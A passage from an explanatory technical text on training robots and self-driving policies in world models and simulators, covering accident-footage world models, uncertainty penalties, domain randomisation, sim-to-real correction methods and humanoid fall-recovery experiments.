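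The Wisconsin researchers trained their own model on ordinary driving from nuScenes and on videos from MM-AU, a public collection of accident footage. In training, they gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users, because a pedestrian takes up few pixels and so contributes little to the average error. When started half a second before impact, this model generated a collision in 86% of the 100 accident scenes.

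The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because it trained on other videos from the same collection. It also differs from Vista and GEM in more than its data, so the accident videos may not account for the whole improvement. But the difference between 12% and 86% is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

A model could also get a high score by generating collisions everywhere. Crash clips made up 41% of the new model's training samples, many thousands of times their share of real driving, and the training did not use importance weights to correct for this. On 50 harmless clips from the accident collection, which look similar to the crash footage, the new model generated a false collision in four (8%), compared with one (2%) each for Vista and GEM. On 100 clips from nuScenes, no model generated false collisions in more than 1%.

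These rates show that the model responds to the scene, but they are still high for ordinary driving. Suppose a collision is imminent in 1 of every 100,000 clips. A false-collision rate of 1% would then produce about 1,000 false collisions for every real one. An agent practising in such a model could learn to be overcautious, and changing how often it practises dangerous scenes would not help, because the false collisions happen in the harmless ones. The harmless clips from the accident collection also came from well before each accident, so a harder test would use near misses, where two vehicles come close without colliding.

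The next experiment tested whether better predictions lead to better decisions. For each of two possible actions, a world model generated a video, software located the other road users in it, and a formula scored the result for safety, progress and comfort. Coming within half a metre of another road user reduced the score sharply. The car would take the action with the higher score. The experiment used the world model to choose actions, not to train a policy, so it is only indirect evidence about rehearsal.

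The first test used 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a driving benchmark based on recorded traffic. In each scene, two driving policies had proposed different paths, one scoring above 0.9 out of 1 and the other below 0.2. Choosing between them with Vista's videos gave an average score of 0.637, and choosing with the new model's gave 0.783. Always choosing the better path would have scored 0.959, and choosing at random would have scored between 0.48 and 0.58. Vista was therefore only slightly better than chance, while the new model picked the better path in roughly four scenes out of five.

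The second test used images from a real van. A person drove it at 2 to 4 metres per second while someone pulled a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across its path. The six trials took place with and without snow, and in some the dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial, the researchers picked five frames recorded before the dummy started to cross and five recorded while the driver was braking for it. The models had to choose between driving on and braking, and the correct answer was whatever the driver had done.

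| Basis for the choice | Correct before the crossing | Correct during the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Vista's videos | 100% | 30% |
| The new model's videos | 90% | 100% |

In Vista's videos, the dummy often stayed at the same distance while the van supposedly drove towards it. For one frame in which the dummy was crossing, driving on scored 0.75 and braking 0.59 with Vista's videos, compared with 0.06 and 0.98 with the new model's. The new model's three mistakes were all braking slightly too early, in the last frame before the dummy moved.

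The new model had not trained on any footage from the van, so its predictions carried over to a new camera and a new place. But 30 correct answers from six trials are much weaker evidence than 30 correct answers from separate trials. Six trials without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 39%. The choice was also simple enough that a rule to brake for any pedestrian in the road would probably have done well. The model never controlled the van, and could not have, because generating one short video took about 23 seconds.

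### Finding more footage of disasters

Most accident footage comes from dashcams, which don't record how the driver steered or used the pedals, so the Wisconsin researchers had to estimate each car's path from the video. Dreamer 4 gives some reason to think that a world model can learn from such footage without those estimates. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, the model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as when it had all of them. It achieved 85% of the possible improvement on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another.

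In another test, the model received actions only for video of Minecraft's ordinary landscape, not for its two other worlds, one of which is full of lava. It still achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement in those worlds. But a model trained without any video of the lava world predicted it poorly. If driving works the same way, accident videos could be useful even without recorded controls, but a model would still need to be trained on some.

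Engineers can also specify the danger they want a world model to generate. The Wisconsin model accepts a set of boxes that specify where another road user will be in each frame. STRIVE, the scenario editor described earlier, generates attacks as paths on a map, and the researchers used the model to turn these into video. Vehicles in the video moved sideways by about 96% of the specified distance, and pedestrians by about 84%. Engineers therefore don't have to rely on the model to predict the danger, but it still has to predict the consequences correctly.

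### Limiting how far a policy can rely on the model

One general way to stop a policy from exploiting a world model's errors is to keep rollouts short, so that fewer errors build up. If a model goes badly wrong in 1% of steps, 86% of 15-step rollouts contain no such error, compared with 13% of 200-step rollouts. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, a method that starts many short rollouts from situations the agent has actually encountered. On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 steps in the simulator as a strong method without a world model did after 3 million.

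Short rollouts limit what an agent can rehearse. At ten steps a second, a 15-step rollout covers 1.5 seconds, so it reaches an emergency only if the recorded starting point is close to one. Starting more rollouts from near misses would help, if the recordings contain any. The critic can in principle account for a crash that happens after the rollout ends, but it learns about crashes only from the same recordings and rollouts.

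Another approach is to penalise the policy for going where the model is unreliable. MOPO, which Yu, Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2020, is for agents that learn from fixed recordings. It trains several networks on the same data and replaces the predicted reward r̂(s, a) for action a in situation s with

r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u(s, a) is the largest uncertainty that any of the networks gives for its prediction, and λ now sets the size of the penalty. If u is a true upper bound on the model's error and λ is large enough, the policy's penalised score can't exceed its real one. The proof uses a version of the simulation lemma. MOReL, which Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues presented the same year, compares the networks' predictions directly. If they differ by more than a threshold, the rollout ends and the agent receives a large penalty.

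These penalties suit an agent that can stay in familiar situations. A robot arm with two ways of picking up a cup should usually choose the one with plenty of data. But in an emergency, the unfamiliar action may work better. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car, and a collision counts as 100 units of harm. The car hits the pedestrian 40% of the time if it only brakes and 10% of the time if it also swerves, so the expected harm is 40 or 10. The recordings contain many examples of hard braking but hardly any swerves, so the penalty for uncertainty is 2 for braking alone and 35 for braking and swerving. Adding the penalties gives totals of 42 and 45. The agent therefore learns to brake without swerving, and it hits the pedestrian four times as often as it would if it did both.

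A smaller penalty would make swerving the better choice, but it would also allow manoeuvres that work only because of the model's errors. MOReL also ends the rollout, and if every action in an emergency leads straight to the same penalty, the policy learns no more from the emergency than from an unsurvivable crash. The agent can learn to avoid the emergency where possible, but it gets no practice at handling one that another driver causes.

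The penalty can also be missing where it matters most. Networks trained on the same recordings can all wrongly learn that close cut-ins end safely. Because their predictions agree, their estimated uncertainty would be low, as with the blind spots described earlier. When the networks do disagree, engineers learn which situations to record or stage next. Sutton's bonus for untried actions also treated unfamiliarity as a reason to gather data, but a test track is a better place than a public road to try unfamiliar actions.

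Dreamer 4 uses a milder restriction, which penalises the policy for moving too far from the behaviour it learned by imitation. The policy therefore stays close to what the players did, which is a similar drawback if none of them handled the emergency well.

### Xiaomi's closed-loop training

The electric-car maker Xiaomi has used a video world model to train a driving policy. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.6 million samples of general video, driving and robot data, plus 78,000 samples of rare events and physical interactions. Of these, 37,000 came from hand-written simulators, 29,000 from another video generator, and 12,000 from public sources such as footage of vehicle collisions. Rare events were about 0.6% of the samples, far below the 41% in the Wisconsin model. The videos from the other generator could repeat its bias towards safe endings,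 although people reviewed them and removed inconsistent ones.

Xiaomi trained the model on the rare events in the first two stages but not in the last, which prepared it for use as a simulator. The paper's example collisions come from the version before that last stage, so they don't rule out that the final version became less accurate about collisions.

The policy's training depended less on this than it might seem, because the simulator detected collisions by checking whether the car's outline overlapped another road user's or an obstacle's, without using the video. The policy proposed a path, a simple vehicle model computed where the car would go, and the world model generated the scene the policy would see next. A van that faded from the video would still have counted in the reward, though the policy would not have seen it. The policy also earned reward for progress and comfort, and lost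 some for leaving the road or coming too close to a collision.

Xiaomi compared the trained policy with two driving policies that had not had this training. The comparison again took place inside the simulator, in 1,000 NAVSIM scenes that Xiaomi had not used in training.

| Policy | Collisions | Scenes completed | Shortest time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 1.4% | 80.3% | 0.50 s | 81.0% |
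| ST-JEPA | 1.2% | 95.2% | 0.61 s | 84.7% |
| Trained in the world model | 0.4% | 96.3% | 0.74 s | 84.5% |

The trained policy made almost the same progress as the better of the two comparison policies, so its lower collision rate doesn't seem to come from timid driving. In one scene, it slowed down four seconds before another vehicle merged, while ST-JEPA braked too late and hit the vehicle. But the percentages represent 4, 12 and 14 collisions. If the counts were independent, two equally safe policies would differ by at least as much as 4 and 12 by chance about 8% of the time.

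All of these collisions happened in the same simulator in which the policy had trained. Xiaomi did compare the simulator with real-vehicle tests for six versions of its driving policy, and reports that the rankings matched. The correlations were −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking, presumably negative because one score rises with good driving and the other with bad. With only six policies, the true size of the first correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.99. Hazardous lane changes and late braking are also much more common than collisions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the drop from 1.2% to 0.4% would carry over to a real car.

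## Training methods that tolerate a wrong simulator

Engineers usually know that their simulator is wrong but not where. If they knew that the simulated floor had too much grip, they would correct it. They can deal with unknown errors by training the agent in many different simulators, letting it work out the real conditions as it moves, correcting the training with real data, or leaving a safety margin. Each method covers some kinds of error, but none reliably covers an effect that is missing from every simulator and from the engineers' real data.

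### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains one policy across many simulators with randomly drawn settings. Let ξ stand for the settings of one simulator, such as the floor's friction and the robot's mass, and let J(π, ξ) be the expected total reward of policy π in that simulator. Training looks for

max over π of E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from a distribution p(ξ).

A policy that does well on average over many simulator settings can't depend much on the exact value of any one setting, so errors in those values do less harm.

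Engineers can randomise a simulator's physical properties, such as friction and motor strength, and its visual ones, such as the appearance of objects. *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (2019) describes an object-pushing robot that worked in reality after training with varied link masses and damping. According to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), researchers in 1995 added random noise to a robot's simulated sensors and motors and arguably achieved the first transfer from simulation to a real robot.

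The main difficulty is choosing how widely to vary the settings. Suppose a delivery robot can see obstacles 2 metres ahead. On a floor with friction coefficient k, it needs v²/(2gk) metres to stop from speed v, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. In each run an obstacle appears, and the robot earns 1 point for each metre per second of speed but loses 100 points if it fails to stop in time.

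If the simulators cover only dry floors, with friction between 0.5 and 0.7, the best policy drives the robot at 4.4 metres per second, the highest speed from which it can always stop in time. On a wet floor with friction of 0.1, the robot would need 10 metres to stop. If the simulators cover everything from 0.1 to 0.7, the best fixed speed is 2.0 metres per second. The robot is then safe on the wet floor but drives at less than half the speed it could safely use on a dry one. Neither range prepares it for a loose mat that slides away when it brakes, because the floor is fixed in every simulator.

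### Why memory helps, and when it can't

A robot with memory could tap its brakes, measure how quickly it slows down, and then choose 4.4 or 2.0 metres per second to suit the floor. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, analysed the advantage of memory mathematically. They assumed a set of M simulators, one of which behaves exactly like reality, and an agent that doesn't know which one. They compared the agent's reward in the real world with what the best policy would earn there if it knew which simulator matched reality.

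For a run of H steps, they proved that the policy with the best average result loses at most a constant times

D√(M³H log(MH)).

D is an upper bound on the average time the agent needs to get from any situation to any other. The total loss grows roughly with the square root of H, so the loss per step shrinks as the run gets longer. This result requires a policy with memory, because a policy without it can't identify which environment it is in, and its loss can grow in proportion to H.

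The proof also shows how the guarantee weakens for rare conditions. Suppose some policy can limit its loss to C in each of M simulators by testing its surroundings first. The policy with the best average then loses at most C on average. Losses are never negative, so even if its whole loss fell on one simulator, it would lose at most M × C there. When the settings vary continuously, the limit is roughly C divided by the share of simulators that closely resemble reality. If only 1 in 1,000 simulators has an icy floor like the real one, the limit is about 1,000 times C.

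Emergencies are also short. With ten simulators, D at its minimum of 1, and the unknown constant assumed to be 1, the formula does not rule out the agent losing everything in any run shorter than about 12,000 steps, which is two minutes at 100 decisions a second.

The requirement that the agent can always recover from a mistake is even harder to meet. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a one-way choice, like picking one of ten doors. Only one door leads to a reward, and it is a different door in each simulator. The agent can't tell which door is right before choosing and can't come back to try another, so it misses the reward nine times out of ten. Braking hard for the first time on an unfamiliar floor can also be a one-way choice.

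### Training on the worst simulators

A policy with the best average score across simulators can still fail completely in a few of them. Suppose the delivery robot has no memory, 1% of its simulators have wet floors with friction of 0.1, and the rest have friction of 0.5. Driving at 4.4 metres per second earns an average of 3.4 points after an average collision penalty of 1, while driving slowly earns 2.0. Domain randomisation therefore trains the robot to drive at the higher speed, and it crashes on every wet floor.

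In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) instead maximised the average score over the worst fraction ε of simulators. With ε set to 10%, wet floors make up a tenth of that worst group, so driving fast averages −5.6 points and driving slowly scores higher. But if only 1 in 1,000 simulators is wet, driving fast averages 3.4 points even in the worst tenth, and the robot learns to drive fast again. Training on the worst tenth multiplies a danger's weight by at most ten, so engineers still have to include rare dangers in enough of the simulators.

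In each round of training, Rajeswaran and colleagues drew 240 simulators and ran the policy once in each. For the first half of training they updated the policy using all the runs, because learning only from failures at the start was unstable. After that they used only the worst runs. The main test was a simulated one-legged robot that had to hop forward. The simulators varied in torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and inertia. A score of about 2,500 meant hopping for the whole episode without falling.

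| Training | Average score | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with middle settings | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| Average over all simulators | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Worst tenth of simulators | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |

Training on the worst tenth lowered the average score by 5% and more than doubled the score at the 10th percentile. That is a good trade for a robot that could break. But the 5th percentile was still well below 2,500, so the robot probably fell in at least one test in twenty.

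Rajeswaran and colleagues also gave every training simulator the same torso mass while varying other properties, then tested the policy with different masses. It worked across a broad range of masses, though not as well as when mass had varied in training. Randomising some properties can therefore protect against errors in others, probably when both disturb the robot in similar ways. All of these tests took place in simulation.

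### Inferring the conditions from recent movement

The delivery robot taps its brakes as a deliberate test, but a walking robot tests the ground with every step, because a leg that slips or sinks doesn't move as the policy commanded. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference in a method called rapid motor adaptation, trained in simulation for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg.

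One method first trains a policy using 17 numbers that describe the simulated conditions, including friction, payload and motor strength. A network compresses these into eight numbers for the policy to use. A second network, the adaptation module, then learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of the robot's states and actions. On the real robot, where the 17 numbers are unavailable, the policy uses this estimate.

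The module trained on runs that used its own early, inaccurate estimates, so its data included stumbling as well as perfect walking. The policy, however, had trained only with accurate information. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) adds a round of training in which the policy learns to act on imperfect estimates. After this training, the two-legged robot Cassie walked on foam and slippery ground without further training in the real world.

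The A1 completed every trial on sand, mud, hiking trails, tall grass and a pile of dirt. It succeeded in 80% of trials across piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% of trials going down steps on a trail. Its simulators had contained no stairs, sinking ground or vegetation. Kumar and colleagues point out that the eight numbers don't have to describe the real ground correctly, as long as they lead to the right movement. The method can handle an effect that was missing from training if it affects the robot in a similar way to one that was included.

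An emergency may be over before the module corrects its estimate. The policy acts 100 times a second, but the module updates only about ten times a second. A tenth of a second after the robot steps from concrete onto ice, four-fifths of the module's history still comes from the concrete. The SafeFall humanoid hit the ground about 0.4 seconds after the warning, which would leave time for about four updates. The policy can still react immediately to the robot's tilt and joint positions, but using the wrong estimate of the floor.

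Some conditions don't affect a robot's movement until they become dangerous, so a faster computer would not solve the whole problem. A robot walking gently on ice may never push hard enough to slip, so it moves as it would on concrete until it has to stop suddenly. Rapid motor adaptation is better suited to lasting conditions that affect ordinary movement, such as a heavy load, a worn motor or soft ground.

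### Correcting the simulator with real data

*System identification* adjusts a simulator's settings until it reproduces real recordings. Rajeswaran and colleagues combined it with EPOpt in a test where their initial guesses about the hopping robot's mass and ground friction were far from the true values. After each episode in the target environment, they gave more weight to the settings that best reproduced the robot's movements, then trained the policy again.

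It took five episodes to get a policy that could hop without falling and 11 to get a good one. Training without a model would have taken more than 20,000 episodes to reach the same level. The target was another simulation, so the early failures did no damage. Identification can correct wrong values only for settings the simulator already has. If the real cause is a loose mat, the method can only find the friction value that best imitates the mat.

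A *residual model* can represent effects that nobody wrote into the simulator. Engineers train a network g on the differences between recorded and simulated outcomes, then add its output to the simulator's prediction:

next state = f(s, a) + g(s, a),

where f is the original simulator. ANYmal's learned motor model is closely related, although it replaced part of the simulator instead of correcting the result. These models need real data from each new robot, and they are reliable only for movements like the recorded ones. A correction learned from walking is little more than a guess in a fast fall.

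### Penalising what could not happen in reality

Real data can also correct the reward. Eysenbach (2020), in *Maintaining the illusion of reality*, describes a method called DARC, which leaves the simulator unchanged but penalises the agent for simulated events that would be unlikely in reality. When action a in situation s leads to s′, the agent receives an additional reward of

Δr = log P_real(s′|s, a) − log P_sim(s′|s, a).

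The correction is zero if the outcome is equally likely in both environments. The agent loses 2.3 points if the outcome has a probability of 50% in the simulator but 5% in reality. If a real corridor has a glass door that the simulator lacks, driving through that spot is impossible in reality, so the penalty is very large and the agent learns to go another way.

DARC doesn't require either probability. It trains one classifier to tell real steps from simulated ones using s, a and s′, and another to do the same using only s and a. Subtracting the second classifier's log odds from the first's leaves only the evidence from the next state, s′. This works only if the simulator is random enough, which engineers can usually arrange by adding noise.

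Eysenbach reports tests in which the "real" environment was also simulated but had a broken joint or an extra obstacle. On three of four tasks, DARC matched or beat training directly in that environment, with only a tenth to a fifth as much experience there. In another test, a simulated humanoid practised with a safeguard that ended the episode whenever it began to fall. Without the safeguard, the DARC agent stood for nearly the whole episode, while agents trained by other methods fell almost immediately.

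DARC can remove shortcuts that exist only in simulation, like the sliding robots in Habitat, but it is much less useful for accidents that happen only in reality. Suppose an action causes a serious accident once in 1,000 real attempts but never in the simulator. The harmless outcome has a probability of 99.9% in reality and 100% in simulation, so the agent loses only 0.001 points, however serious the accident would be. The agent never receives a penalty for the accident itself because it never happens in the simulator. The classifiers also need real recordings of the places where the two environments differ.

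### Adding a safety margin

Engineers can also train the agent to stay away from situations where the simulator is unreliable. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, set a limit on the agent's expected cost, as SafeDreamer does. They proved that

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + [γL/(1 − γ)] × average of W(s, a).

W(s, a) is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. Unlike total variation, it stays small when simulated and real positions differ only slightly. L limits how quickly the expected future cost can change from one state to a nearby one.

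Nobody knows W without real data, so SPiDR estimates it from disagreement among randomised simulators. For each step in training, several simulators predict the next state from the same situation and action. The variance of their predictions, added up over all the numbers that describe the state, gives a measure v(s, a). Training then replaces the cost c(s, a) with

c(s, a) + λv(s, a),

where λ sets the size of the margin. If three simulators predict that a robot's speed after braking will be 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second, the variance is about 0.007. If they predict 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8, it is about 0.43, so the agent has a strong reason to avoid that action.

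As and colleagues proved that a policy that meets the limit in training also meets it in reality, provided the penalty is at least as large as the simulator's possible effect on the cost. Disagreement between simulators is a valid substitute for that effect only under the further assumptions that the possible states lie within a bounded range, the simulators' predictions always have some spread, and reality is close to the average of the simulators.

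That last assumption measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if something possible in reality is impossible in every simulator. The proof therefore doesn't cover effects that all the simulators lack. If none of them includes the glass door, they may all predict a clear path, and the agent would get no warning from disagreement between them. Like SafeDreamer's limit, the guarantee covers only the average cost, not rare catastrophes.

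As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two real robots, running each policy five times on a remote-controlled race car and ten times on the four-legged Unitree Go1. The car had to reach a goal among obstacles. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn without moving any joint into the outer 25% of its range, where its legs might collide. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the limit on safety violations in simulation but far exceeded it on both robots, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it on both.

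The margin reduced performance only slightly. On the Go1, rewards fell by about as much between simulation and reality as they did with ordinary domain randomisation. The car performed better with SPiDR because the other policies drove faster and often overshot the goal. The Go1 did not fall in any trial, but ten trials without a fall are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26% for any one policy. The trials tested normal driving and walking, not emergencies.

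Choosing λ took some real trials. As and colleagues recommend starting with a large value and reducing it on the real robot until the measured cost is close to the limit. Even the first trial is safe if the starting value is large enough, but engineers have to judge how large is enough from what they know about the simulator.

Another test, with a simulated car, shows that widening the range of settings is not always enough. The training simulators used a simplified vehicle model, and the test simulator added tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour. Ordinary domain randomisation still exceeded the limit when the throttle range was widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, presumably because no throttle setting reproduces the missing tyre forces. SPiDR stayed within the limit, although its training simulators also lacked those forces. Driving more cautiously probably helped, since tyre forces matter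 less at low speed. A margin can therefore protect against a missing effect if that effect causes harm in situations where the simulators' predictions already differ.

Like the uncertainty penalties in MOPO and MOReL, the margin could also discourage an unfamiliar manoeuvre that would work in an emergency.

### Finishing the training on the real robot

Some tasks are so hard to simulate that engineers may prefer to train robots on them in the real world. Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) give sponges, marker traces on a whiteboard and pouring water as examples in *SLAC*. They used a crude simulator to teach a robot a set of safe movements, then let the real robot learn how to combine them.

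The simulator contained rough shapes, such as a board the robot could touch and an obstacle it might hit, but it did not look realistic and gave no reward for any particular task. The robot learned a set of *latent actions*, short commands that a network turns into sequences of joint movements. Each command has several parts, and training encouraged each part to control one thing, such as the camera's direction or contact with a table, while affecting everything else as little as possible. A separate reward discouraged movements that could damage the robot.

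On the real robot, reinforcement learning then chose among these commands instead of setting each joint directly. A two-armed robot on wheels learned tasks that required contact with objects, such as sweeping up rubbish, in less than an hour of practice and without human demonstrations. If a command works slightly differently in reality, the robot can learn to choose another one. SLAC therefore tolerates errors in appearance and contact physics that would cause a policy trained only in the crude simulator to fail.

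The safety of the practice still depends on that simulator, because it determines which movements count as safe. If it leaves out the weight of a full bucket, for example, a movement that was harmless in simulation could tip the robot over. An hour of practice is also very unlikely to include a rare emergency, so Hu and colleagues' method could teach a response to one only if somebody staged it on the real robot.

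## Robots and other machines that rehearsed failures

Falling is the emergency with the most real-world trials, because researchers can knock a robot over as often as its hardware can withstand. There is less evidence on broken parts, racing crashes and unstable fusion plasmas, but each shows something that falls don't.

### Four-legged robots that right themselves

The first convincing trials used ANYmal. In *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues put the robot in nine random poses, including one almost upside down and some in which it lay on its own legs. A policy trained in simulation turned it upright every time. Lee and colleagues then built a fuller controller, which failed three times in more than 100 falls. They laid the robot on the ground in 50 different poses for half of the experiments and disturbed it while it stood or walked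 for the other half.

ANYmal normally estimates its height from the feet touching the ground, but this estimate drifts badly when the feet slip or lose contact. Lee and colleagues instead trained a network in simulation to estimate height from the robot's tilt and joint angles. Without this network, the controller sometimes switched to walking while the robot was still lying down, and the robot jumped up and hit itself. The problem appeared only when the robot was down, so tests of ordinary walking would probably have missed it.

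Later work has tried to go beyond flat ground. *Learning an Adaptive Fall Recovery Controller for Quadrupeds on Complex Terrains* (2024) trains on varied ground shapes and surface properties, and its policy is meant to run on several models of robot. *FR-Net* (2025) adds a network that predicts which parts of the robot are touching the ground and how its mass is distributed.

### Humanoids that stand up again

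Getting up is harder for two-legged robots. In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025), Xialin He and colleagues present a system called HumanUP. They first trained a policy to find any way to stand, using a simplified body shape and only weak limits on movement. The motion it found took less than a second, which would be unsafe on a real robot. They slowed the motion to 8 seconds and trained a second policy to follow it from thousands of random lying poses, with the full body shape, varied ground and strict limits on movement.

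The second policy controlled a Unitree G1 in tests on concrete, brick, stone tiles, muddy grass, a grassy slope and snow. The robot got up from its back in 78.3% of trials, compared with 41.7% using the manufacturer's controller, which plays back a fixed sequence of movements. These percentages would match 47 and 25 successes in 60 trials each. The fixed sequence worked on firm, flat concrete, but the robot caught its arms between bricks and tiles and slipped on snow. The learned policy also sometimes failed on the slope and the snow, mostly because of poor footing.

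In simulation, the same policy had succeeded 95.3% of the time. A variant whose second stage kept the simplified body shape succeeded 94.0% of the time, even when the simulated test used the full shape. On a real flat floor it failed all five trials, which its simulated score did not predict. The researchers believe the real contacts did not match those in its training.

*Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes HoST, which learns to stand without a reference motion. In simulation, the robot practised standing up from the floor, from a slope, and with its trunk supported by a platform or a wall. The real G1 robot then stood up in 20 of 20 trials, five in each of these four settings. A version trained without a term that discourages jerky reactions stood up in 11 of 20 and failed every trial on the slope.

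Xu, Li and colleagues got a very different result when they compared HoST with their own system, FIRM, in *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025). They ran HoST's official code, which succeeded in 99.4% of simulated trials on flat ground but only 1 of 10 real trials on a flat mat. The robot's legs often crossed as it rose, and it fell over again. HoST's designers had used the same model of robot, so small differences in setup may matter a great deal. Each group may also have tuned its own system more carefully than a competitor would. I would not treat either 20 out of 20 or 1 out of 10 as HoST's true success rate.

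FIRM learns both to fall and to get up, starting from a few human demonstrations reduced to key poses. Every demonstration included a full fall, so a policy trained on them alone would have treated every stumble as a full fall. To address this, Xu, Li and colleagues joined the early part of a fall to a pose at a similar height from the recovery that followed, which gave the robot examples of catching itself. On the mat, the robot got up in 10 of 10 trials with FIRM and in 10 of 10 with the manufacturer's controller. On slippery plastic sheets, it got up in 8 of 10 trials with FIRM and 7 of 10 with the manufacturer's controller, which is no real difference.

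### Trapped under furniture

All of these robots had room to stand. In *ROOF* (October 2026), Lu, Yu and colleagues trained a G1 to get up from beneath an obstacle, where pushing straight up can make matters worse. It spent half of its final training on open ground, so that it kept practising ordinary recovery, and the other half under a single flat plate that either moved freely or could only be lifted.

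A reward for standing gives little guidance to a robot that is still stuck. Lu and colleagues therefore measured how much of the robot remained covered:

D = Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ),

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the distances that body part i would have to move along two horizontal directions to clear the plate. If a forearm has 10 cm to go and a thigh has 25 cm, D is 35 cm, and pulling the forearm out reduces it to 25 cm. The robot earns this reward only when D falls below its previous minimum for the episode, so it can't collect more by rocking back and forth. It is free to crawl out or push the plate away.

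Under the plate that could only be lifted, the policy succeeded in 88.5% of simulated trials, compared with 18.9% when trained without the rewards for making room. Practice at getting up without obstacles carried over only partly to getting up under the plate. HoST and HumanUP, which had never practised under obstacles, stood up in more than 97% of simulated trials on open ground but in only 59.8% and 34.4% under this plate.

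The results on the real robot varied widely from scene to scene.

| Real scene | Recoveries | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 20 of 20 | 84–100% |
| Loose board | 10 of 13 | 50–92% |
| Table | 27 of 35 | 61–88% |
| Equipment case | 12 of 16 | 51–90% |
| Long wooden box | 12 of 14 | 60–96% |
| Block and loose planks | 8 of 10 | 49–94% |
| Pile of timber | 19 of 33 | 41–73% |
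| Board and ladder | 7 of 29 | 12–42% |

Across the seven obstacle scenes, the robot recovered in 95 of 150 attempts. The loose board was closest to the training conditions, but the robot still failed in three of 13 attempts there. In simulation, the policy had escaped from loose plates 98.6% of the time. At that rate, the chance of three or more failures in 13 attempts would be less than 1 in 1,000, so the policy lost some performance between simulation and reality even in a familiar scene.

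The ladder caused a different kind of failure. As the robot pushed up against the board, an arm could slip between the rungs and get hooked at the forearm, and the robot then either lifted the ladder with it or stalled. Limbs also got wedged in the timber. The training plates had no gaps, so the robot had never practised freeing a trapped limb. It also had no camera or touch sensors to show what was holding it. More accurate friction in the simulation would not have helped much with either problem.

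### Landing without breaking

It is harder to measure how well a robot falls than whether it stands up. Comparing repair costs would require breaking many robots, so researchers measure forces instead. In hardware trials, Meng and colleagues pushed the G1 while it was walking and tripped it while it was running at 3 metres per second. It braced with its elbows and turned its hands up out of the way. Gentle pushes that it could recover from never triggered the landing policy.

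Their simulated results depended heavily on the training conditions. After a first stage with simplified collision shapes and random starting poses, the robot still hit its head or hands in 43% of simulated falls. After a second stage with the full shapes and starts taken from recorded losses of balance, the rate dropped to 0.7%. HumanUP's failed variant had also trained with a simplified body, so simplifying collision shapes seems risky when the emergency itself involves contact.

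*Robot Crash Course* (Strauch, Müller and colleagues, 2025) balances a soft landing against reaching a final pose chosen by the user, and demonstrates controlled falls on a real two-legged robot. Choosing the pose could be useful if it makes getting up easier. Meng and colleagues object that this work used a small robot and left out motor damage. Shi and colleagues also moved their policy to a real humanoid, which formed the same protective triangle with its arms as it had in simulation.

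### Walking with a broken leg

A robot can also prepare for damage without simulating it. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a six-legged robot that learned to limp. Before any damage, a search in simulation built a repertoire of about 13,000 gaits for the intact robot. The search sorted gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground and kept the fastest it found of each type, so the repertoire included gaits that hardly used a particular leg.

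After the damage, the robot worked through a short loop:

1. Try the gait with the best predicted speed on the real robot.
2. Measure the speed actually achieved.
3. Lower or raise the predictions for similar gaits, leaving very different ones almost unchanged.
4. Repeat until a tested gait is nearly as fast as the best remaining prediction.

If a gait that relies on the broken leg fails, the robot skips other gaits that rely on that leg. In tests with five kinds of leg damage, including missing legs, the robot usually found a working gait within two minutes. These gaits were several times as fast as the standard hand-designed gait on the same damaged robot. The method also worked on a robot arm with 14 different joint faults.

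The simulator only had to suggest behaviors to try, and the robot chose among them by testing them in the real world. This makes the method unusually tolerant of simulator errors, but it only works in emergencies where several bad attempts are acceptable. Rapid motor adaptation, the method that infers conditions from recent movement, has since replaced the search in many walking robots because it takes a fraction of a second. It is less suited to damage that makes the robot move in ways its training never included.

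Recent work on humanoid robots includes small tests of how they handle faults. When HoST's designers randomly cut torque from the real robot's motors, it stood up in all three trials at each dropout ratio tested up to 0.15, but in none of the three at 0.2. Xu, Li and colleagues cut all torque for half a second while FIRM was in control, and the robot kept its balance. A robot can apparently withstand a brief or partial loss of power, but these demonstrations don't establish a failure rate.

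### A glove and two tied fingers

In 2019, OpenAI trained a human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. A standard algorithm chose the moves, and the learned policy had to carry them out without dropping the cube. The policy trained only in simulation, using domain randomisation to vary properties such as the cube's size and the friction of the fingers. Whenever the hand performed well at the edge of a property's range, the training algorithm widened that range. The policy also had a memory, which let it adjust to the current hand and cube.

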